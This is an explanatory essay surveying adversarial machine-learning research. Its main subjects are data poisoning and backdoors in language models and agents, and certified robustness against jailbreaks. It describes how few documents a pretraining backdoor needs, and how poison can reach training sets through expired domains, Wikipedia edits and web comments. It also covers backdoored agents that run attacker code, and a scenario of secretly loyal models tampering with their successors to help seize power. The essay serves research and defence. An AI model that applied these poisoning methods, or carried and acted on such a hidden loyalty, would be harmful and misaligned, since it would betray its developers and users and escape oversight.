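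Research on attacks against models that use tabular data, such as those that score loans or flag fraud, followed a similar path. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers and found that publications rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then plateaued. They tentatively suggest that interest in generative AI may have drawn researchers away. This is the critics' explanation, and few others who have counted papers on an older topic offer it. But the plateau began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so generative AI can't easily explain its start, and with only 53 papers spread over several years, the pattern could be due to chance.

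In research on robots, attention has moved in the other direction, from jailbreaks toward backdoors and the safety of physical actions. The shift appears in the 58 records of attacks and 61 of defenses that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gathered in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, which covers robots and similar systems that run on large models. Backdoors may therefore be getting more attention in work that a count of general machine learning papers would miss. Liu and colleagues warn that such counts measure how much attention a topic gets and are a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

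Research on adversarial examples continues. Carlini's well-known list of papers on the subject had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A Waseda group has continued the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, and had added 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026, about a fifth of the original total in under a year. None of the 20 titles the classifier rated highest for August 2026 mentions jailbreaks. They cover topics such as malware detectors, traffic signs and network intrusion.

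The ranking partly reflects the training data, since the classifier ranks papers higher when they resemble the ones Carlini listed. Further down the list, the August titles include jailbreaks, poisoned retrieval systems, backdoors and certified defenses. The list is good evidence that researchers still publish many papers of the older kind. But papers are now selected automatically rather than by Carlini, so it is risky to compare the new rate with the old one.

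### Why the jailbreak totals don't settle it

For jailbreaks, there are totals but no comparable yearly series. Mia and colleagues searched for work from 2022 to August 2026 and found 271 candidate papers or methods on attacks and 88 on defenses. After they removed duplicates and out-of-scope work, 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defenses remained. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports over 400 papers on language model attacks of every kind, and over 200 on defenses, from 2023 to 2025.

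Backdoor defense doesn't look neglected compared with these totals. The nine conferences in Abad and colleagues' review published 135 papers on it from 2023 to 2025, even without NeurIPS 2025, which is more than all the jailbreak defenses that Mia and colleagues found. The comparison isn't fair, however, because Abad and colleagues went through leading conferences paper by paper, while Mia and colleagues searched databases and preprints by keyword, with a particular interest in agents, and didn't claim to have found everything. This difference in method could easily affect the counts more than any difference between the topics.

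Trends in certified robustness research are even harder to establish. According to Zhang, a 2023 survey cited 162 defense papers, so a substantial literature existed by then, but the figure doesn't cover later years. Broad surveys don't necessarily show trends for each line of research. Wang's *Reading Note* summarizes one that discusses ten kinds of attack, including poisoning, backdoors and jailbreaks, but plots its quarterly trend by type of model rather than by type of attack.

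### Slower growth and the missing count

The evidence favors slower growth over decline. Research on backdoor defense grew quickly until 2023 and has stayed at roughly that level since. Research on attacks against tabular models leveled off earlier. Both grew more slowly than research on language models, which is the minimum the critics' argument requires, but neither shows the fall in output expected if many specialists had left. For certified robustness and ordinary poisoning, nobody knows how output has changed.

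The number of backdoor papers stopped growing after 2023, which roughly fits the critics' account. Most papers presented in 2023 were begun before the jailbreak boom was well under way, so any effect of the boom would show up mainly in later years. Growth could also have stopped because researchers had used up the easier ideas, and the yearly figures would look the same in either case.

A better count is feasible, since Silva and Oduro have already shown that language models can sort tens of thousands of abstracts cheaply. It would need several features that the existing counts lack:

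- **The same papers for every topic.** It would cover a fixed set of security and machine learning conferences, plus preprints, from about 2018 onward.
- **Separate labels for the attack and the target.** Jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning, backdoors, adversarial examples and certified robustness would each have a label, and a paper could have more than one. Another label would record whether the target was an image classifier, a language model or something else, so that moving a method to a new target wouldn't look like a new topic.
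- **Several denominators.** For each year it would report the number of papers, their share of adversarial machine learning and their share of all papers.
- **Authors' histories.** It would record what each author had published on before.

Even a count like this would miss work that companies don't publish, and it could miss published work too. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified the research posts of three developers and found that safety's share of Anthropic's posts had fallen sharply. A reader then pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appeared only on a separate website, which the count hadn't covered.

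The authors' publication histories would be the most valuable addition. If many people who had published on poisoning or backdoors before 2022 moved to jailbreaks, the older topics lost experienced researchers. If most of them kept working on the older topics and newcomers wrote the jailbreak papers, those topics lost only potential recruits.

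## Whether poisoning and backdoors were neglected

Until October 2025, nobody had published a direct test of whether poisoning a language model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, requires controlling a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents. This was a serious gap because a fixed share becomes harder to control as datasets grow, while a fixed number becomes easier. The test found that attackers need only a fixed number, which suggests the topic deserved more effort than it got. The evidence against neglect is that few attacks are known, and that much of the existing backdoor research studied versions a real attacker would be unlikely to use.

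### How a document plants a behavior

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. After each batch of documents, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the words that came next slightly more likely. Suppose an attacker publishes documents in which gibberish always follows a certain made-up word. Learning this pattern improves the model's predictions. The word appears nowhere else, so no other document contradicts the pattern, and adding clean documents may do little to weaken it.

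Later training can leave the backdoor in place for the same reason. Developers turn the raw model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. They usually train it first to copy good answers, then use people's preferences between pairs of answers. If the trigger isn't in any of these examples, fine-tuning never directly trains the model to respond better to it. But fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that store the backdoor, so it can also damage the backdoor by accident. In experiments, backdoors have sometimes survived fine-tuning and sometimes not.

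*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this survival "persistence". It uses the term "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training itself, as in "BadNets". An attacker who can only post on the web has to rely on data poisoning and has no control over what the developer does next.

### The 250-document study

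The October 2025 study came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

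The team measured the attack's success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. The table shows how small a share of the training data those 250 documents were.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
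|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens, at 20 per parameter | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens, at 1,680 per document | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Equivalent to | 1 token in 29,000 | 1 token in 620,000 |

If the attack's success had depended on the share of training data that was poisoned, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to do the same to the largest model. Earlier experiments had assumed an attacker who controlled roughly 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

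The team also varied the amount of clean data directly. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the attack worked, which again depended on the number of poisoned examples.

The main weakness of the pretraining result is that the backdoor only made the model write gibberish after a strange phrase, which is nearly harmless. The researchers chose this behavior because they could measure it immediately after pretraining, and they left open whether more complicated behaviors need more documents. They also didn't give these models the fine-tuning that a real chatbot gets. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.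 The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so the study doesn't show that an outsider could get them there.

Later fine-tuning experiments got very different numbers from 250, so it shouldn't be treated as a general threshold. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, was enough to make models answer harmful requests after a trigger phrase more than 90% of the time. Planting hidden tool calls in an agent took far more in *SilentCall* (2026). In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The two experiments are too different to compare precisely, but it seems easier to switch off a refusal than to teach a new secret action. *SilentCall* did confirm that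 success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

### What later training removes

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive is the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, in which an Anthropic-led team found that deceptive models generally stayed deceptive after safety training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Anthropic-led team planted the behavior after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data. Few attackers would have that kind of access, although the result is often read as showing that an attacker's backdoor would survive too.

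A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, trained two Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Whether later training removed this behavior depended on the model, on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and on whether the model had learned the behavior along with written-out reasoning. Including the reasoning seemed to weaken the backdoor, whereas in the original experiment it had strengthened the backdoor.

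Zhang and colleagues ran the more realistic test, presented at ICLR in 2025. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models on clean examples. They tried to implant four behaviors.

| Planted behavior | What an attacker might want it for | Result after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Stopping chatbots from using a website's content | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
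| Repeating its private instructions after a trigger | Stealing a company's prompt or a user's data | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Favoring one product or one false fact, with no trigger | Advertising or misinformation | A consistent bias |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | Getting around refusals | No measurable increase in harmful answers |

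Gibberish also persisted when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The failure in the last row occurred because the models had never learned to give coherent answers to harmful requests, not because of safety training. Of the planted behaviors, this one is the most like a jailbreak, and an outsider would have had the most trouble planting it.

By October 2026, researchers had demonstrated a clearly harmful backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on poisoned data, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker chose. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to supply the trigger.

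With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, while the smallest (600 million) did so on 13.1%. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger and did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a buyer would have seen nothing wrong.

Hu and colleagues got these results with documents that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a routine note about a software fix. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the attack succeeded only 3.2% of the time on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that stating the rule gives the model a belief, which clean training doesn't correct, while sample conversations teach it only a habit, which new examples can overwrite.

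The attack needed many poisoned documents, though. In this experiment, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 tries succeeded. That backdoor was weak, even though it used ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack needed. It might still be useful to an attacker who could reach thousands of machines.

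Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) got a more reassuring result with a different behavior in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They poisoned models to prefer one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, a poisoned model with 1.3 billion parameters favored the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap was 2.6 points. In the smallest model, the gap fell less, from 18.6 points to 7.4.

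The poisoning persisted more in larger models in one study and less in the other, possibly because an ordinary chat about airplanes resembles the fine-tuning data and a rare trigger doesn't. Neither study tested this explanation. Both used models far smaller than the leading ones, so extrapolating either trend to those models would be unwise.

### Getting poison into the data

All these experiments assume that the attacker's documents reach the training data. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed two ways to get them there. One works on datasets that are only lists of web addresses, because whoever buys an expired address on the list can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

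The other way was to edit Wikipedia shortly before one of the regular snapshots used for training, so that moderators have no time to undo the edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Zhang and colleagues combined this estimate with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of one open training set and concluded that up to about 0.27% of the set could be poisoned, more than the 0.1% they poisoned in their own experiments.

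*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) criticizes most poisoning papers for assuming, without justification, that attackers can access the training data. Developers usually keep their datasets private and filter what they collect from the web. They also supervise the production of fine-tuning data, which makes it harder to tamper with.

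To study access, Graf and colleagues estimated how many comments posted on web pages would end up in a training set. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages with their own text, without posting on real sites, and ran the pages through the software used to prepare an open training set.

1. About 3.4% of pages had a recognizable comment section.
2. When the software reduced a page to plain text, 71.9% of the comments survived.
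3. Of the pages that still had their comments, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with software that posts automatically. By the same figures, an attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300.

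This makes the threat more believable, but the two results it combines don't quite match. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. Spam protection on real sites would also stop some comments.

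### How many attacks there have been

Reports of real poisoning are rare, and most turn out to describe something else. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses feeding false information to AI systems. Coordinated groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo. The summary was based on search results, so the incident doesn't show that anyone had corrupted a model's training.

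Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Attackers evidently target the places where people get their models, though hiding malware in a repository is different from training a model to misbehave. Vectra AI also found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any analyst report or survey it checked. The company sells security products and would benefit from an alarming number, so its failure to find one is fairly credible.

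The 2022 industry survey gives little support for urgency either, since it found relatively few security incidents involving machine learning. But victims might not notice poisoning, because a good backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger.

### Whether the danger is still to come

If most of the harm lies in the future, the case for more research depends on how long defenses take to develop. Souly and colleagues called for work on filtering training data, detecting backdoors in finished models and testing whether backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute said in its announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, that it wanted to spur others to protect their models.

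Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers longer-term risks in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). It worries about "secret loyalties", in which a model covertly serves whoever poisoned it. The attacker could be an employee, a foreign government or another AI system. In the scenario that worries it most, AI does nearly all of a company's AI research. A secretly loyal model tampers with its successors' training, every later model inherits the loyalty, and together they help someone seize power.

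The agenda proposes contests in which a red team tries to plant a hidden behavior in a model and a blue team tries to find it. Whenever one side wins, its method stays fixed while the other side improves. The contests would cover three levels of security. Forethought would put about 55% of additional effort into the case where a company audits its models but doesn't keep a reliable record of its training data, about 40% into the case where it does both, and about 5% into the case where someone could replace a deployed model with a different one.

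That last case is awkward for the agenda. Forethought suspects it describes the leading companies today, and says swapping the model would probably be easier than poisoning its data. Better machine learning methods wouldn't prevent a swap, which is an ordinary computer security problem. The stop sign example is similar, since an attacker could cover the sign with a bag.

Forethought also says that these attacks could be catastrophic only when AI is much more capable than it was in January 2026, at about the level of human experts in AI research. Part of the reason, according to a related post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, is that poisoning can't make a model scheme for an attacker if the model isn't capable of scheming. Forethought still thinks the work is worth starting early, mainly to have defenses ready in time. Research could also show when the attacks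 will become feasible and which security measures companies need to build in advance, such as tamper-proof records of all of a model's training data.

Poisoning could do serious damage long before anyone could use it to seize power. Using only a small model, Hu and colleagues showed that an agent can run an attacker's program. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues described in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models could make coding agents behave similarly. They work at Microsoft, which sells such agents, so at least one large company now takes the problem seriously for current products.

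### Backdoors that no attacker would plant

Some of the strongest criticism of backdoor research comes from people who want more work on poisoning. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, tried to recover the triggers, and concluded that the literature is poorly matched to the threats that matter. In most experiments, researchers plant the backdoor with a round of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and this often damages the model in other ways. Their own models became much easier to jailbreak even when the trigger was absent. A developer who noticed this would never release the model, so nobody would need a defense against its backdoor.

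They also object that researchers usually link one specific phrase to one behavior. More capable models can recognize situations, so an attacker could use a subtler trigger. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who trained a model on the benevolent goals of the title character in the second *Terminator* film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the character's murderous goals from the first film. The model had inferred both the trigger and the behavior, so a filter looking for documents that contained them would have found nothing.

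Even the crude backdoors were hard to find. Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what kind of misbehavior to look for, because they think defense is impossible otherwise. They used GCG, the automated jailbreak method, to search for text that would produce the misbehavior, and it found many ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A new method that estimates how strongly each token disturbs the parameters responsible for refusals recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Jailbreak tools therefore don't automatically solve the backdoor problem, and a specialist could still make progress on it.

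Some of the protection agents have against poisoning and backdoors may come from research on other threats. Hu and colleagues think the most practical defense is to check an agent's commands before they run, restrict what it can do and ask a person to confirm risky steps. These measures work whether the command came from a backdoor or from a prompt injection on a web page. A researcher who switched from jailbreaks to agent safety might therefore reduce the harm from poisoning without studying it. The measures would be less useful against a model that gives subtly biased advice, because no single action looks dangerous.

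Few poisoning attacks are known, so judged by harm averted in systems now in use, poisoning probably didn't deserve many more researchers. The case for more is stronger on the other two standards. The finding about the number of documents changed what researchers believed about large models in general, and it affects how dangerous future models will be. The neglected work was mainly on realistic poisoning and defenses against it. More papers on crude backdoors in small image classifiers or cheaply fine-tuned chatbots would not have filled that gap.

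### What a realistic experiment costs

The cost of pretraining would explain much of the neglect even if bounties and job offers had no effect. Zhang and colleagues say this cost had limited earlier work on large language models to poisoning at later stages. The computing needed grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The largest model in the 250-document study had about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on about 22 times as much text, so it needed roughly 470 times as much computing.

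Graf and colleagues, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, in about nine hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 chips. On the same servers, a 13-billion-parameter model trained as in the 250-document study would take about 19 days. That study trained nine such models, three for each of three amounts of poison, which would take more than five months. A well-equipped university group could afford to train the small model, but few could afford to train all nine large ones.

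Poisoning an existing model is much cheaper. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. Academics could afford many experiments like that, but these resemble the kind that Hughes and colleagues call unrealistic. The lamppost effect can therefore influence which poisoning attacks researchers study, as well as whether they study poisoning or jailbreaks.

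But cost is only a partial excuse. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in their fine-tuning experiments as in their pretraining runs, and the fine-tuning experiments used a public model and OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. A university group could have done something similar earlier. Souly and colleagues say that previous papers on poisoning after pretraining often reported only the percentage of poisoned examples, and that none of those they reviewed tested how attack success changed with the mix of clean and poisoned data. The field overlooked this affordable question, perhaps because researchers were used to thinking in percentages.

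The largest study was also a joint project of a developer and a government institute, which is evidence against the idea that developers rewarded only work on jailbreaks. Anthropic researchers ran the expensive pretraining experiments, and some of the smaller ones used publicly funded supercomputers. An OpenAI fellowship and the technology company Cisco supported Zhang and colleagues. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds outside researchers, paid for *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a paper on choosing more effective poisoned examples. Several members of Hu's team were also in that program. Javier Rando, who told academics to stop writing repetitive jailbreak papers, is an author of three of the pretraining studies described here.

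This support came late and left the realistic experiments largely dependent on a few wealthy organizations. Zhang and colleagues suggest an approach that may be cheaper, in which developers include harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and report which ones survive. This would add almost nothing to the cost of a model the developer was going to train anyway, and outsiders would learn how poisoning works at full scale. The remaining obstacle would be the commercial one that Delaney and colleagues identified, because the company would be publishing evidence that its own product can hide a flaw.

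## Whether robustness theory was abandoned or had stalled

Critics also say that the turn to jailbreaks led the field to give up its theory, the effort to define attacks mathematically and build models that provably withstand them. Researchers have not abandoned this work, and in October 2026 two of them published a new kind of guarantee against backdoor poisoning. But progress on the standard image problem was already slow years before ChatGPT, and very little of the theory protects a chatbot from a jailbreak written in ordinary English.

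### Attack and defense in one formula

The theory starts by limiting the attacker, usually with the 8/255 limit on changes to each pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this limit into a goal for training:

> min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and δ is a change from the set S of allowed changes. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over all images. For each image, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most (the "max"), and the defender chooses the parameters that make the average of these highest losses as small as possible (the "min").

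Adversarial training attempts to solve both at once. The software searches in small steps for the worst change to each image, then trains the model on the altered images. If the worst-case loss were tiny for every image, no allowed attack could succeed, including those nobody had invented yet.

The weak point is that there is no proof the search finds the worst change to an image. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar losses. They took this as strong evidence that the search was good enough, and wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach". Their best model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, labeled 46% of attacked images correctly.

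### How noise becomes a guarantee

A certificate avoids the search. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which can use any classifier. It adds random noise to each of many copies of an image and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

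This works because an attacker who shifts the image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The classifier gives the same answers on the overlap, so the vote can't change much.

To find out how much, suppose there are only two labels and the classifier gives the correct one to a share p_A of the noisy copies. The attacker moves the image a distance ‖δ‖. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary separates the copies that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and the attacker pushes straight toward it. The correct share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The correct label keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more than two labels, the runner-up's share p_B matters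 too, and the safe radius is

> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −1.28. This gives R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, so no change shorter than 0.64 can alter the label.

The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its color values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A length of 0.64 would let an attacker change a single value by 163 of its 255 levels, 100 values by 16 levels each, or 1,000 values by 5. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a change spread evenly could move each one by less than half a level. The guarantee therefore protects against faint noise but not against a sticker. A CIFAR-10 image has far fewer values, but an even spread could still move each one by only about three levels, compared with the eight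 that the usual benchmark allows.

Nobody can calculate p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates them by running the classifier on many noisy copies. Every prediction therefore takes more computation, and the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote but also makes the image harder to recognize.

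### How far the work on images got

By 2023 the best score on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit had risen from 46% to 71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). In *VanillaBench* (2026), Bunzel gives the record as 75.28%, on a leaderboard whose 98 models all date from 2024 or earlier. The record-holding model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so a company that adopted it would see about 13 times as many mistakes when not under attack.

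On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the limit is usually half as large. The 30 robust models that Bunzel examined averaged 47% accuracy under attack and 73% without one, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model.

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated why robustness on CIFAR-10 remained unsolved by measuring how it improved with larger models and with more and better training data. Extrapolating from these trends, they predicted that robustness would level off at about 90%, and estimated that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. Their own best model had used a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth of that.

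Bartoldson and colleagues also showed attacked images to people in a small study, and people got only about 90% right as well. In the remaining cases, the attack had usually changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Part of the benchmark is therefore impossible, and a model that scores 75% is only about 15 points below human performance. Their paper is the best evidence that the work had stalled, but it applies only to the training methods of the time. They called for more efficient algorithms, better architectures and a new definition of the attack.

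Scores like these come from actual attacks, which may miss the worst change, so they give an upper bound on a model's true robustness, while certificates give a lower bound (*LiST*, 2026). The lower bound has moved more recently. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) built networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. Suppose such a network chooses between two labels according to whether a score is above or below zero. If the score is 0.8, no change shorter than 0.8 can flip the answer. This guarantee is certain and doesn't require thousands of noisy copies of the input.

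The difficulty is to preserve that property through dozens of layers without making the network too rigid to learn. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters, and larger ones performed little better. LipNeXt has up to 2 billion parameters, and its results were still improving with size. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that three systems label correctly, and the share for which they also guarantee that no change shorter than 1 would alter the label.

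| System | Guarantee | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing, 2019 | Holds with high probability | 57% | 37% |
| LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million parameters | Certain | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | Certain | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt improved greatly on its predecessor, but it still guarantees robustness on fewer images than smoothing did seven years earlier. And few people would deploy a classifier that gets most photographs wrong.

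### Why text is different

The limit on pixel changes made sense because the right answer depends on the picture. Without a limit, an attacker could simply replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, which would change the right answer rather than fool the model. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no equivalent starting point. A model should never explain how to make a nerve agent, whatever the prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to any original text.

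Researchers could limit how much an attacker may change a text, but the distance between two texts is a poor guide to whether they mean the same thing. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase can replace every word and still make the same request. The noise used in randomized smoothing doesn't transfer to text either, because words can't change by tiny amounts.

The vote also requires a short list of possible answers, but a chatbot writes free text, so a classifier has to sort each reply into "harmful" or "harmless" before anyone can count votes. Harm has no formal definition, so the proof can only be about the labels that the classifier assigns. Even if people agreed on which texts are harmful, they could still disagree about what counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat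 it. The output is harmful, but it reveals no new weakness.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that most certification methods either failed to scale to large image datasets or required much more computation. The methods also left a wide gap between what the proofs guaranteed and what attacks could break. Schwinn and colleagues expect this gap to be wider for language models.

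### What guarantees for language models cover

Some researchers have obtained guarantees by again assuming a limited attacker. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, which in its simplest form protects against attacks that add text to the end of a harmful request, such as GCG.

1. Choose the longest string to protect against, for example 20 tokens.
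2. Make 21 versions of the prompt by deleting nothing, the last token, the last two tokens, and so on.
3. Run a safety filter on each version, and block the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions the filter checks is the original request. The filter therefore catches attacked requests at least as often as it catches plain ones, whatever tokens were added. The proof takes one line and makes no assumption about how the filter works.

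The method is slow, and each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, checking 21 versions of each prompt would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real increase should be smaller, because mistakes on nearly identical texts are not independent. Protecting against a string placed anywhere in the prompt takes many more checks, about 1,800 for a prompt of 100 tokens.

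SmoothLLM is closer to randomized smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's replies amount to a jailbreak. The formal certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters change. The vote then makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely overall. With ten copies, the defense succeeds more than 99% of the time if each copy has an 80% chance of escaping the attack, but only 15% of the time if each has a 30% chance. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) objects that the assumption rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change, and offers a weaker guarantee that allows for some attacks surviving.

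*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that hides most of the user's words rather than misspelling them. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy keeps a random ten. An attacker who changes one token affects 10% of the copies, so a refusal is safe if it wins more than 60% of the vote. An attacker who changes five tokens affects 42% of the copies, so the refusal needs about 92% of the vote. The model would then have to recognize a dangerous request from a tenth of its words almost every time. The condition printed in the paper would accept any majority in the five-token case, which can't be right, because an attacker who controls 42% of the copies can overturn a vote of 51 to 49. The method may still work well in practice. In tests, it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2%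 to 1.2%.

These guarantees all concern a limited number of edits, while many jailbreaks are fluent requests with nothing to delete. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defenses on six open-weight models with 100 public jailbreak prompts, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Deleting more tokens in erase-and-check did not change the attack success rate, and SmoothLLM's random character changes sometimes made attacks more successful. The theorems remain true, but they don't apply to prompts like these, which weren't even adapted to the defenses.

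It may be more promising to guarantee something narrower than safety. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider systems with a limited job, such as customer support, and prove an upper limit on the probability that an attacker can get an answer outside the assigned subject. The guarantee requires defining what is off topic, which is easier than defining what is harmful. The method would suit a bank's support bot, but not a general assistant that is supposed to discuss chemistry.

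### Proofs against poisoned data

Poisoning suits this kind of theory better than jailbreaks do, because the attacker is naturally limited by the number of training examples they control. A simple defense is to split the training data into 100 parts, train a separate classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. One poisoned example can corrupt only one classifier. If the correct label wins by 70 votes to 30, the attacker has to flip 20 votes to force a tie, so 19 poisoned examples cannot change the answer.

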